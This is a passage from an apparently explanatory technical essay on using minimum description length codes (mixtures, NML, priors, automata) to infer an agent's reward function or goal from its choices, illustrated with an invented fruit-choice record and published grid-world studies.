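A predictive plug-in code, which Rissanen and the statistician A. P. Dawid both described in 1984, makes similar predictions without an average. Before each choice, both sides fit the weights to the choices so far and use that single fit to encode the next one. An ordinary best fit fails because after two apples it gives a pear a probability of zero, so encoding a pear would take infinitely many bits. Grünwald fixes this by adding imaginary observations. With one extra apple and one extra pear, the plug-in code is exactly the mixture under the uniform prior, and with half of each it is the mixture under the Jeffreys prior. Grünwald and Roos point out that such exact matches are special to models whose parameters are the probabilities of the outcomes. For other reward families, the two codes can usually be made similar but not identical. The plug-in code needs no integral,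 but it needs a new fit before every action, which is slow if each fit is a full run of inverse reinforcement learning.

### The fruit record under five priors

With a uniform prior on P(apple), a record with a apples in n choices has the probability

P_mix = 1 / [(n + 1)·(n choose a)].

The sender could produce a code of this length by first giving the number of apples, which has 41 possible values and takes 5.36 bits, and then identifying one of the 5.6 billion orders of 28 apples and 12 pears, which takes 32.38 bits. The total is 37.74 bits. The two-part code with the exact share of apples also started with 5.36 bits but needed 40.61 in all, because it still reserved codewords for records with other numbers of apples after the sender had specified 28.

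The totals below are arithmetic on the invented record. In the two-weight family each weight has its own independent prior of the type shown.

| Prior on each weight | One weight, bits | Two weights, bits | Shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on P(apple) | 37.74 | 36.30 | Two weights, by 1.4 |
| Jeffreys | 38.25 | 37.07 | Two weights, by 1.2 |
| Uniform on w from −8 to 8 | 39.45 | 39.17 | Two weights, by 0.3 |
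| Normal on w, standard deviation 10 | 40.10 | 40.50 | One weight, by 0.4 |
| Normal on w, standard deviation 100 | 43.42 | 47.11 | One weight, by 3.7 |

Every row uses the same record, and both normal priors are centred at zero. The two-weight code is shorter than the one-weight code in the first three rows only. In the last two rows, the literal record is shorter than either code, at 40 bits, so a user who also considered the indifferent agent would select that agent.

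### Why a wide prior penalizes every added weight

Only weights in a limited range fit the choices well, and the prior determines how much they contribute to the average. For large samples, *The Lindley paradox* (2016) writes this average, the marginal likelihood, as the best-fit probability times the volume of parameter values consistent with the data, divided by the volume of all plausible values. For each weight, doubling the standard deviation of an already wide prior roughly doubles the second volume and leaves the first unchanged, which halves the average and makes the code about one bit longer. The code for a family with two weights therefore grows by about one bit more than the code for a family with one. On the fruit record, the selected family changes when the standard deviation passes about 7.5.

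A prior with a standard deviation of 100 amounts to near certainty that the agent almost always picks the same fruit, though it may look cautious to someone who knows nothing about the agent. About 96% of the prior lies beyond ±5, where the agent picks its less preferred fruit less than 0.7% of the time. After a single apple, the code gives a pear a probability of only 0.8%, so a pear on the second choice would take 7 bits. The one-weight code has to learn only once that the agent picks both fruits, but the two-weight code has to learn it separately for the morning and the evening, because the evening weight starts from its own prior.

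Statisticians know the extreme case as Bartlett's paradox. Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, illustrate it with n normally distributed observations of known variance σ². The simpler hypothesis fixes the mean, and the other gives it a normal prior with variance τ². The Bayes factor in favour of the simpler hypothesis contains the factor

√(1 + nτ²/σ²),

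which grows without limit as τ increases. The other factor depends on the data but cannot fall below a fixed positive value. A sufficiently wide prior therefore favours the simpler hypothesis whatever the data.

For any fixed prior, more data can overcome the penalty. If the agent kept choosing in the same proportions, the second weight would save another 0.08 bits per choice. Even with a prior standard deviation of 100, the two-weight code would then be shorter after about 95 choices. But however long the record is, someone could choose a prior wide enough to reverse the result. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) warns that priors can heavily influence model selection even with large samples.

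An infinitely wide uniform prior on w does not integrate to one, so it can't give a code length for the whole record. One fix is to use the first few observations to turn it into a proper distribution and then encode only the rest. Grünwald and Roos require every family to set aside the same observations, so that the code used for them cancels in the comparison. Suppose the sender sets aside one apple and one pear from the morning and one of each from the evening. The other 36 choices then take 32.86 bits with one weight and 31.17 with two, which favours two weights by 1.7 bits. The result no longer depends on the width of the prior, but it does depend on which observations are set aside. These must include at least one apple and one pear for each weight, since otherwise the average still diverges.

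Ormerod and colleagues propose another repair, cake priors, named after the saying about having your cake and eating it, because users can have a diffuse prior and still draw sensible conclusions. The priors under the two hypotheses widen at different rates, chosen so that the terms that would cause the paradox cancel. In their examples, the result is essentially the usual penalty of (1/2) log n per parameter. If n is 40 for every weight, that penalty favours two fruit weights by 0.54 bits.

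### Jeffreys' prior and NML

For the fruit weight w, the Jeffreys prior on p = P(apple) has density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which is highest near 0 and 1. On the scale of w, it is a bell-shaped curve around zero with a standard deviation of π. Unlike a uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior is the same distribution whichever scale the user starts from.

The Jeffreys prior gives equal probability to ranges that contain equally many distinguishable weights, which connects it to NML. For large samples from a well-behaved family with k weights, the mixture code has a length in nats of about

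−ln P(x | ŵ) + (k/2) ln(n/2π) + (1/2) ln det I(ŵ) − ln h(ŵ),

where ŵ is the best fit. The last two terms depend on where the best fit lies. Under the Jeffreys prior, h(ŵ) is √det I(ŵ) divided by its integral over all weights. The two occurrences of det I(ŵ) cancel, leaving the logarithm of the integral, and the whole expression becomes the approximation to the NML length. Grünwald concludes that for exponential families, a broad class that includes the two fruit families, model selection with the Jeffreys prior becomes indistinguishable from NML as the data grow.

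With 40 choices, the Jeffreys mixture and NML are already close. The mixture uses 3.00 bits more than the best fit for one weight and 5.02 for two, while NML uses 3.11 and 5.31. They agree less well when the agent never varies. If it had picked 40 apples, the one-weight code would take 3.49 bits with the Jeffreys prior and 3.11 with NML, and this gap approaches half a bit as the record gets longer. The uniform prior on P(apple) would take 5.36 bits, so its advantage on the actual record comes from the agent's moderate preferences. *Nonsubjective priors via predictive relative entropy regret* describes a similar weakness for regret averaged over the data. The Jeffreys prior does not minimize the worst average regret because its regret is too high at the boundary of the parameter range, but a sequence of slightly modified priors that approach it can.

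*Extendable MDL* (2013) reports that MDL theorists normally regard codes based on the Jeffreys prior as inferior to NML, but argues that the Jeffreys prior is optimal when coding proceeds step by step. Combining MDL with exchangeability, the condition that the order of the observations is irrelevant, leads directly to the Jeffreys prior.

The Jeffreys prior needs a family without redundant weights. If the reward has separate numbers for the apple and the pear, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero everywhere, and the formula defines no prior until the user removes one of the numbers. An ordinary prior doesn't require this step. For example, independent normal priors on the two rewards, each with standard deviation s, are equivalent to a normal prior on their difference with standard deviation 1.41s. The mixture merges all pairs with the same difference, so the redundant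 number adds at most half a bit, compared with 2.66 bits when the (1/2) log2 n formula counts it as a parameter.

A very long record can still favour indifference under the Jeffreys prior. Ormerod and colleagues discuss a 1987 experiment in which a person tried to influence a random event generator by thought. The experiment recorded 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials, or 50.02%. A standard significance test rejects pure chance with a p-value of about 0.0003. The mixture favours chance by 4.2 bits, because the best-fitting success rate saves 9.4 bits and the free parameter adds 13.6. Most of the prior covers success rates far from one half, which so many trials rule out. If a small effect were real, its saving would grow in proportion to the number of trials while the penalty grew only logarithmically, so the mixture would eventually favour the effect.

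### Goal-seeking and reactive behaviour

A mixture can also compare a reward-based description with one that involves no reward. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this for an object moving on a grid. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their goals and others by how they work. A stone's path is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground, while a strong Go program's moves are easier to predict from the goal of winning than from its numerical weights.

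Their grid contained walls and four balloons of different colours in fixed positions. At each step the object could move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocked it. The goal-seeking description had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and each goal gave a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else. The reactive description predicted each move from the object's last move and from what was in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). The four last moves and six things that could be in front give 24 contexts, each with its own probabilities for the next move.

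Orseau and colleagues used the error rule for goals, not softmax. For a given goal, the best actions are those with the highest long-run value. The object takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, choosing evenly within each group. Suppose it takes T actions, of which M are among the best for the goal. Then

P(actions | goal, ε) = D·(1 − ε)^M·ε^(T − M).

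The factor D accounts for the choice within each group and doesn't depend on ε. If b of the K available actions are best at some step, that step contributes 1/b to D when the object takes a best action and 1/(K − b) when it doesn't.

They then averaged over ε with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Since D stays outside the integral, the only calculation needed is a standard one, the beta function:

∫ (1 − ε)^M·ε^(T − M) dε = M!(T − M)!/(T + 1)! = 1/[(T + 1)·(T choose M)].

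The probability of the actions under the goal is therefore

P(actions | goal) = D / [(T + 1)·(T choose M)].

Apart from D, this is the formula for the fruit record with a uniform prior on P(apple). It corresponds to a message that gives how many actions were best, at which steps they occurred, and which member of the group the object chose each time. A goal that makes every action equally good, such as a constant reward, has M = T and D = 1/K^T. Its code is longer than the literal record by log(T + 1), so the goal explains nothing, even though every action is consistent with it.

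The last step is to average over the four goals with weights of 1/4. The resulting code is at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats longer than the code for the goal that fits best. The sender doesn't specify a goal with this code, but could do so and average only over ε. For the reactive description, Orseau and colleagues averaged over the move probabilities in each context, again with uniform priors. If the object has been in a context m times and made a particular move c of those times, the code predicts that move with probability (c + 1)/(m + 4).

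Both descriptions started with a probability of one half, so the shorter code was also the more probable description. Their code lengths for several paths, in nats, were:

| Path | Reactive | Goal-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Indirect route to a balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
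| Change of target midway, one goal throughout | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Change of target midway, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |

The literal record takes ln 4 nats per move, or 34.66 nats for the 25 circling steps. The goal-seeking code is longer, so none of the four goals helps predict the circle. Neither description compresses the random moves, which take 138.63 nats in the literal record. On the straight path, the 6.85-nat gap corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. The indirect route counts as goal-seeking even though the shortest path needed only 36 steps. Orseau and colleagues attribute this classification to how hard that balloon was to reach.

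### A prior over sequences of goals

On the path with a change of target, the object heads for one balloon, turns back before it arrives, and goes to another. If the object must keep the same goal throughout, many of its moves look like errors whichever goal is chosen, and the reactive code is 27.65 nats shorter than the goal-seeking code. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change, giving a switch at step t a prior probability of 1/(t + 1). This made the goal-seeking code 34.19 nats shorter than the reactive code.

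The path was the same both times, so the prior over sequences of goals determined which description was shorter. In their form of the switching rule, a switch at step t adds ln(t + 1) nats plus the logarithm of the number of goals. At step 20 with four goals, this is 4.4 nats, far less than the 61.84 nats that switching saved. Switching adds freedom to the model, as the second fruit weight did, but here the fit improves so much that no reasonable penalty for one switch would cancel the gain.

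The codes for the numerical parameters have smaller effects. For 25 moves that all match the goal, replacing the uniform prior on ε with the Jeffreys prior would shorten the goal-seeking code by 1.1 nats. The same replacement would shorten the reactive code by 1.0 nat for each context that the object visited six times, making the same move each time. These reductions are small next to the gaps for the circle and the change of target, but they could matter for the straight path if it passed through enough such contexts.

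The switching rule did not combine well with the exact average over ε, so in this case Orseau and colleagues replaced the integral with an average over 50 evenly spaced error rates from 0 to 1. They expect this grid to start degrading after a few hundred steps, which was longer than most of their paths. The spacing rule for two-part codes suggests why, since a spacing of 1/49 is best for about 7,200 steps if the object errs half the time, but for only about 285 steps if it errs 1% of the time. A long record of nearly perfect behaviour therefore needs a finer grid near zero.

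Averaging over four equally weighted goals is easy. For an unrestricted set of reward functions, Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes the reward. They note a problem if the prior on reactive programs also penalizes computation time. Goal-seeking descriptions carry no such penalty for planning, so if every reactive program has an equivalent goal, everything might look goal-seeking. One possible correction they suggest is a goal prior of 2^(−2ℓ), which doubles the code length of every goal. The grid experiments did not test this correction. Coding theory gives no reason to choose a factor of two over 1.5 or 3, so a user who adopts it is making their own judgment about how much evidence a complicated goal should need.

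### When the parameter code cannot matter

In some comparisons, the choice of code for the error rate does not change which goal has the shorter total length. Suppose there are two actions at each step, exactly one of them is best under each goal, and both goals use the same error rule. One goal matches 20 of the agent's 25 actions and the other matches 18. Since D is 1, the mixture with a uniform prior on ε takes log2 26 + log2 (25 choose 20) = 20.40 bits for the first goal and 23.58 for the second. Under NML, the best-fit lengths are 18.05 and 21.39 bits. Adding the parametric complexity, which is 2.80 bits for both goals, gives totals of 20.85 and 24.18.

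The first goal also wins under any other code for ε that both goals share, as long as the error rate stays below one half. At a given ε, the record is ((1 − ε)/ε)² times as probable under the first goal as under the second, which is always more than one. Averaging over ε with any prior, or choosing the best value from any grid, preserves this order. NML preserves it too, because it divides both best-fit probabilities by the same sum. Only the code for the goals themselves could reverse the result. Under the uniform mixture, the second goal's codeword would have to be more than 3.18 bits shorter than the first's.

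The argument depends on all of its conditions. With four moves, two directions may be equally good for reaching one balloon, while only one is good for reaching another. The factor D then differs between the goals, and a goal with fewer matches can have the shorter code. The comparison also changes if one goal has an extra parameter, such as a separate error rate for the evening.

If the error rate ε can exceed one half, a goal and its opposite explain an agent's actions equally well. An agent that matches a goal in 20 of 25 actions matches the opposite goal in the other 5, so an error rate of 0.2 with the first goal gives every action the same probability as an error rate of 0.8 with the second. With a uniform prior on ε from 0 to 1, the actions take 20.40 bits to encode under either goal, and a goal that matched only 4 actions would take fewer, 18.33 bits. With a uniform prior on ε from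 0 to one half, the goal with 20 matches takes 19.40 bits and its opposite takes about 29.

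## Getting a single reward function from a refined code

NML selects the two-weight family for the fruit record by 1.0 bit, which favours the hypothesis that the agent's taste for apples changes between morning and evening. But a family contains infinitely many reward functions, and anyone who wants to report what the agent values, or act on its behalf, usually needs one of them. A refined code selects only the family, so the user has to choose the function.

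### Picking weights within the chosen family

Four methods give four different answers. The figures here and in the other fruit calculations below are arithmetic on the invented record.

| Method | Morning weight | Evening weight |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.73 | 0.20 |
| Luckiness estimator, v = 4p(1 − p) | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior on P(apple) | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| Two-part code, four cells of P(apple) | 1.95 | 0.51 |

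The best fit requires no further decisions, and NML already uses it to calculate the probability of every record. But it works badly when the agent always makes the same choice. If the agent had picked apples on all 20 mornings, the best-fitting morning weight would be infinite.

Grünwald and Roos regard a slightly different estimator as the main way to estimate parameters within MDL. It picks the weight that maximizes P(record | w)·v(w), where v is the luckiness function of the NML code, so the estimate comes from the same code that selected the family. The v in the table in effect adds one apple and one pear to the counts for each time of day, so an agent with 20 apples in 20 mornings gets a weight of 3.04. With a smooth v and plenty of data, the estimate nearly equals the best fit.

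If v is a probability density, this estimator gives the peak of a Bayesian posterior. But the peak of a density can move when the user changes the scale of the parameter. With a uniform prior on P(apple), the posterior for the morning peaks at P(apple) = 0.85, which corresponds to w = 1.73. Converted to the scale of w, the same posterior peaks at 1.50. The luckiness estimate stays the same because v is not converted the way a density is.

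A user can also keep the whole posterior. Under the uniform prior, the two-weight family gives a 33% probability that the evening weight is negative, which would mean that the agent prefers pears in the evening. The single values in the table don't show this. The posterior can also cover the families. If the indifferent, one-weight and two-weight families have equal prior probabilities, their posterior probabilities are 5%, 26% and 69%.

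The drawback is that predictions from a posterior need not match any reward function. The posterior for the evening gives a 54.5% probability that the next choice is an apple and a 30.8% probability that the next two both are. A fixed weight with the same first prediction would give 29.8% for both. Grünwald and Roos call predictions like these "out-model", because no member of the family makes them. Someone who only needs to act on the agent's behalf can use the posterior mean. A plan's expected reward is linear in the weights, so the plan that does best on average over the posterior is also the best plan for the mean weights.

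The remaining method is to choose the family with NML and then send the weights in a two-part code. This gives a finite message with a defensible number of digits. The user must again choose a grid, range and scale, which can no longer change which family is selected but can still make the result look odd. For example, with eight equal cells for w from −8 to 8, both weights round to 1, so the user would report constant tastes after selecting the family meant for changing tastes.

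Grünwald and Roos report that the known consistency and convergence results for two-part estimators hold for luckiness estimators in general. They see no conceptual or mathematical need for a countable grid, although some MDL researchers once thought that two-part codes on such a grid would produce inherently better estimates.

### Selecting the family and the weights together

Grünwald and Roos show that choosing a family and then a reward can be done in a single step. The user lists the reward functions from all the families together, gives each a luckiness value, and picks the one that maximizes probability times luckiness. If the families are equally favoured and v is constant within each, this agrees with NML as long as every reward has a luckiness value of 1/C, where C is the normalizing sum of its family.

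For the fruit record, that gives a luckiness value of 1/8.61 to each reward in the one-weight family and 1/39.61 to each reward in the two-weight family. The best rewards in the two families then take 38.36 and 37.36 bits, the same totals as before. If every reward on the list had the same luckiness value, the joint search would return the best fit in the largest family.

The length assigned to a reward therefore depends on which family it appears in. The constant reward w = 0.85 takes 38.36 bits in the one-weight family but 40.56 bits in the two-weight family, where it appears as the pair (0.85, 0.85), even though it predicts the same choices in both.

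### Stating the goal and averaging out the rest

Often the user cares about only some of the parameters. An error rate is necessary for calculating probabilities, but it may be of no interest in itself. Statisticians call this a nuisance parameter. A hybrid code states the part that matters and averages over the nuisance parameter:

L = −log2 π(goal) − log2 ∫ P(actions | goal, ε)·h(ε) dε.

Here π is the probability that sets the length of the goal's codeword, and h is the prior on the error rate ε. The goal-seeking code of Orseau and colleagues becomes a hybrid if the sender names one balloon instead of averaging over all four.

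In the fruit example, a goal could specify which fruit is better in the morning and which is better in the evening. There are four such goals, so specifying one takes 2 bits. With one error rate ε for the whole day and a uniform prior on ε from 0 to one half, "apple all day" matches 28 of the 40 choices and takes 38.75 bits in total. "Apple in the morning, pear in the evening" matches 26 and takes 40.83. The sender therefore picks "apple all day", without having to choose a grid for ε.

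The hybrid suits discrete goals better than it suits softmax weights. A larger noise scale can offset larger rewards, so averaging over the noise scale also averages over how strongly the agent cares, leaving only the ratios between weights. For the fruit agent, that would be the ratio of 1.73 to 0.20.

The code for the goals is still crude. Averaging over ε does not justify giving each of the four goals 2 bits.

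### When every candidate is a complete reward function

A refined code saves bits because one code serves all the members of a family. Suppose instead that every candidate is a fully specified reward function with a fixed noise scale, such as "w = 1 all day". Each candidate is then a family with one member, so its parametric complexity is zero, as it was for the indifferent agent. A Bayesian mixture changes nothing either, since there is only one reward to average over. What remains is

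L = −log2 π(candidate) − log2 P(record | candidate),

which is the crude two-part sum. All the cost of complexity now lies in the code for the list of candidates, and refinement has removed nothing arbitrary.

A reward built from features shows how much this code can matter. Suppose there are ten possible features and a reward simply adds 1 for each feature on its list, so that a subset of the features specifies the reward completely. A code with equal codewords takes 10 bits for any subset. For choosing variables in a regression, Grünwald and Roos suggest first stating how many of the m variables to include and then which ones, which takes

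log2(m + 1) + log2(m choose k)

bits for k variables. With ten features, a reward that uses two takes 8.95 bits and a reward that uses five takes 11.44. The smaller reward gains an advantage of 2.49 bits that it doesn't have under equal codewords. Both codes are complete, in the sense that their probabilities add up to one, so neither wastes anything that a refined code could recover.

### Grouping the same rewards differently

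There are many ways to sort rewards into groups, between the extremes of a list of complete rewards and one large family. The grouping can change the result even if the rewards, the data and the refined code stay the same.

Suppose an agent picks four apples and two pears, and the only candidate rewards are w = 0, w = 1.10 and w = −1.10. The two nonzero rewards make the agent pick its preferred fruit 75% of the time. Encoding the six choices takes 6.00, 5.66 and 8.83 bits under the three rewards, respectively. The user gives every family an equally long codeword, applies NML within each family, and reports the best-fitting member of the family with the shortest total code.

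| Families | NML lengths, bits | Reported reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward alone | 6.00, 5.66 and 8.83 | w = 1.10 |
| Indifferent; prefers one fruit | 6.00 and 6.50 | w = 0 |
| Does not prefer pears; prefers pears | 6.23 and 8.83 | w = 1.10 |

In the middle row, the family of agents with a preference contains both 1.10 and −1.10. Its normalizing sum over six choices is 1.79, which adds 0.84 bits to the length of every record. The reward of 1.10 fits only 0.34 bits better than indifference, so indifference gives the shorter code. Using an equal mixture of the two rewards instead gives almost the same length for the family, 6.51 bits. The same six choices can thus give different answers to "does this agent have a preference?" and "which of these three agents is it?"

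Grouping also affects which reward function is chosen for the fruit record. With 16 grid values of P(apple) for each time of day, there are 256 reward functions. If each has an 8-bit codeword, the total is 40.08 bits for the best reward with changing tastes and 43.30 for the best with constant tastes. If the sender instead uses one bit to say whether tastes are constant, followed by codewords of equal length within each group, the 16 constant rewards take 5 bits each and the 240 changing ones take 8.91. The totals become 40.30 bits for the best constant reward and 40.98 for the best changing one, so the choice switches to constant tastes.

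Refining the code within the two groups switches the selection back to the group with changing tastes, which now has the shorter code by more than one bit. Many of the 240 rewards are so similar that 20 choices per time of day can't distinguish them, and NML doesn't add code length for the differences between them. Refinement therefore affects the result when groups contain similar members, but the user still has to choose the groups.

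### Tasks as automata

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) works with complete reward functions on an infinite list. It infers a task, meaning a set of acceptable paths, from one or two demonstrations and describes the task with a deterministic finite automaton. This is a machine that reads a sequence of symbols, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. The states serve as memory, so an automaton can express rules about the order of events.

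The agent moves on an eight-by-eight grid with coloured tiles for lava, water, drying and recharging. At each step, wind has a 1 in 32 chance of pushing it down. The true task is to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. If the agent touches water, it must also visit a drying tile before recharging. In one demonstration, the wind pushes the agent into the water and it makes a detour to a drying tile, which would be surprising if its only goal were to recharge.

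An automaton defines a reward function that gives λ at the end of a path the automaton accepts and 0 at the end of any other path. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call λ the rationality. The agent follows a softmax policy based on long-run value. Once λ is fixed, the automaton determines the probability of every path, so each automaton is a family with one member.

The code for an automaton gives the number of states, the accepting states, and each transition from one state to another. It omits the transitions that stay in the same state, and the receiver fills them in by default. With n states and m listed transitions, the length grows roughly as m log n. The method then looks for the automaton with the lowest "energy",

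energy = size + θ·surprise,

where size is the length of the automaton's code and surprise is −ln of the probability of the demonstrations. They set θ to 1.

Trying automata in order of size would be slow, because each one requires a new plan for the agent. The search instead uses the current automaton to find a path that makes the demonstrations look surprising, such as a direct route from the water to the charger. It labels this path as a failure, or as a success if that would help more, and generates small automata that agree with the labels collected so far. It then uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, to choose whether to replace the current automaton with a new one.

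Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, the search was given a single incomplete demonstration and the requirements that the agent recharge and avoid lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In the second, it was given two complete demonstrations, and the search space contained every automaton over four colours. The energy fell sharply at about iteration 15, when the search identified one colour as leading to a state with no way out.

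| Experiment | Guided search, seconds | Random choice of where to change a path, seconds | Enumeration by size, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete demonstrations | 542 | 764 | 617 |
| One incomplete demonstration | 353 | 464 | 820 |

The guided search also reached lower energies in fewer iterations than either alternative. In both experiments, it recovered the rule about drying. But the learned automata differed from the true one in cases that the agent could hardly reach within the 15-step planning horizon, and many alternative automata had exactly the same energy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that without other information, no method could learn to avoid lava from a grid that has none. The experiments are good evidence that the search is efficient, though they involve only one task on one grid. Because all the methods minimize the same energy, the experiments don't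 test whether this code for automata is better than another.

### Rationality and units

The energy has no term for the bits needed to encode λ, and most of the experiments don't need one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fixed λ at 10, and a receiver who knows this in advance needs no bits for it. They got nearly identical results when they set λ separately for each automaton to bring the agent's success rate as close to 80% as possible. The receiver could calculate that value from the automaton, so encoding it would take no bits either.

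They also suggest estimating the success rate from the demonstrations when there are many. The rate would then depend on the data, so the sender would have to state it. With m demonstrations, the rate has m + 1 possible values, and stating it takes log2(m + 1) bits with codewords of equal length. This number of bits is the same for every automaton, so leaving it out would not change their order.

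The value of λ can matter more than the length of its code. Suppose that on its last step the agent can either complete the task or fail. With λ = 10, completing the task is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as failing, and a demonstration that ends in failure adds about 10 nats to the surprise. With λ = 5, it adds about 5 nats. A fixed λ therefore determines how complicated an automaton can become to explain away one apparent mistake.

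Size and surprise are also in different units. Size is the number of bits in a binary string, whereas surprise uses the natural logarithm and so is in nats. Adding them with θ = 1 treats a bit as if it were a nat. To get a total in bits, θ would have to be 1.44.

For an automaton with three states and four colours, a transition takes log2 4 + 2 log2 3 = 5.17 bits, since the sender has to name the colour and two states. In a consistent code, an extra transition is worthwhile if it reduces the surprise by more than 5.17 bits, or 3.58 nats. With the mixed units, it has to reduce the surprise by more than 5.17 nats. A transition that saves 4.5 nats therefore belongs in the shortest message but raises the energy, so the mismatch acts as an extra preference for small automata.

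### One automaton or several

In a follow-up, *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) changed the language for tasks, describing a task with several automata that must all accept the agent's path. For example, one automaton could encode the rule about avoiding lava, and another could encode the rule about drying.

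With several automata, it is no longer obvious which description is smallest. Two automata with three states each are neither smaller nor larger than a pair with two and four states. The code has to settle this. Lauffer and colleagues join the codes of the separate automata, state shared information such as the number of colours only once, and give the size of each later automaton as a change from the one before. They describe the energy in bits, but their formula for size uses natural logarithms, so apart from a few constants it has the same unit as the surprise:

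size = 3 + 2 ln m + 2 ln s + (f + 1) ln m + z(ln s + 2 ln m).

Here m is the number of states, s the number of symbols, f the number of accepting states and z the number of listed transitions.

In an invented task, the agent must see A before B and also C before D. A single automaton for this task needs five states and eight transitions, for a size of 49.1 nats. Two automata, each with three states and two transitions, have a combined size of 28.7 nats. Both descriptions accept the same paths, so they define the same reward function and give the demonstrations the same surprise. The new code therefore shortens the description by about 20 nats, or 29 bits, far more than any difference between the codes for the fruit weights.

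On the same grid and demonstrations as before, the new version found a set of three automata that captured the task exactly. The single automaton from 2021 had allowed a sequence of tiles that the true task forbids. Both versions took about the same time and needed a similar number of labelled paths, fewer than 60. The true task is a combination of simple rules, which suits the new language. For a task that doesn't split up like this, the new language could favour the wrong automaton.

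### Measuring the model part of a one-part code

A one-part code contains no codeword for a reward, but we can still ask how many of its bits are due to the model. In an appendix, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* approaches this question through the regret. For a two-part code, the regret is the length of the model's codeword plus the bits lost by using a model that fits slightly less well than the best-fitting one. The regret is therefore an upper bound on the codeword's length, and the two are nearly equal for large samples. For NML, the regret is the parametric complexity, which doesn't indicate which member of the family the data favour.

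For neural networks, the main text uses another approach to estimate how much the network has absorbed. It adds up the code lengths of the data as the network learns from them one item at a time, then subtracts the code length of the same data under the finished network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls this estimate "not rigorous". Both quantities are only upper bounds on the ideal lengths, so subtracting one from the other need not give an upper or lower bound on the difference between the ideal lengths.

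*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses a variational code, which chooses a distribution over parameters instead of single values. The model part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to that distribution, which measures how far the data have moved it. Parameters that the data leave uncertain add little. All these ways of counting can be applied to the two fruit weights:

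| Way of counting | Model part, bits | Remaining bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code with four cells | 4.00 | 32.47 | 36.47 |
| NML regret | 5.31 | 32.05 | 37.36 |
| Learning one choice at a time, by subtraction | 4.14 | 32.16 | 36.30 |
| Variational code | 2.88 | 33.42 | 36.30 |

The last two rows use a uniform prior on P(apple), and the variational code uses the exact posterior. These two rows have the same total code length but divide it differently. The total does not determine how much of it belongs to the reward, so a user who reports "the complexity of the agent's reward" has to say which split they used. Only the first row has a codeword that a receiver could decode into two weights.

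*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also describes requential coding, a method that does transmit a model. The sender draws artificial data from a trained "teacher" model and sends them to the receiver, who trains a "student" on them and ends up with a definite model. Because any typical sample will do, the message length for each step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, plus a small overhead. In principle, a sender could transmit a reward this way, by sending artificial choices to which the receiver fits the weights. The overhead includes 4 bits per step, which is negligible for large batches of text but would add 160 bits if the sender transmitted 40 fruit choices one at a time. The method needs no grid for the parameters, but both sides have to agree on the starting point and the training procedure, which affect the model the receiver gets.

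### Universal codes for the list of candidates

If all the arbitrariness lies in the code for the candidates, one remedy would be to use a code that no other code beats by much. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that such two-part codes, called universal, exist. For any data set, the shortest message under a universal two-part code is longer than the shortest message under any other two-part code by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the paper also constructs families of codes that approach this guarantee as the networks get larger.

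The guarantee applies to the length of the message, not to the hypothesis that produces it, so two universal codes can favour different rewards as long as their total lengths differ by no more than the constant. That constant can easily exceed the 3.2 bits at stake in the fruit record. According to the paper, the constant becomes negligible only as data sets get more complex, and for a network of limited size, the conditions restrict the code lengths of only some of the functions the network can compute.

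Finding the shortest message is also difficult. The paper tested a variational code on transformers trained to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. A hand-built network needed about 870 bits for the model and none for the training answers, and it was right on all the test sequences outside the training range. Training with the same criterion from a random start produced a network that needed 2.8 million bits for the model and was right on 60.4% of those sequences. The hand-built network gave a much shorter message, but standard training never found it. Someone who represents a reward with a neural network could face the same problem, and the reward they report would then depend on the search as well as the code.

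### Simplicity and the planner

None of these methods helps if the choice rule, or planner, is unknown too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't solve this. For any behaviour, one can pair a planner that always produces that behaviour with a reward of zero everywhere, or a planner that maximizes immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. In any reasonable programming language, such pairs are among the simplest that fit. The reversed pair, like the agent that favours the fruit it values less, is about as simple as the original. Since these pairs all predict the same behaviour, the right one can't be identified by any code for the reward's parameters. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the user has to add assumptions about what people want or how they plan, because observation alone can't supply them.

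## Testing whether the code decides the answer

No published study appears to compare these codes on reward weights. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who use description lengths to infer which decision strategy a person follows. The candidate strategies are rules for choosing between options, and the free parameters are error rates or the shares of several rules in a mixture. The psychologists mostly compare NML with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds (1/2) log n per parameter.

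### Strategies, errors and mixtures

Davis-Stober and Brown simulated 25 people choosing between two options, with two different pairs of options and 30 choices per person for each pair. They considered three strategies. Take The Best uses only the most reliable cue that distinguishes the options, Dawes's rule counts the cues in favour of each option, and Franklin's rule also weights those cues by reliability. Take The Best predicts the first option in both pairs, and Dawes's rule predicts the second in both. Franklin's rule predicts the second option in one pair and the first in the other.

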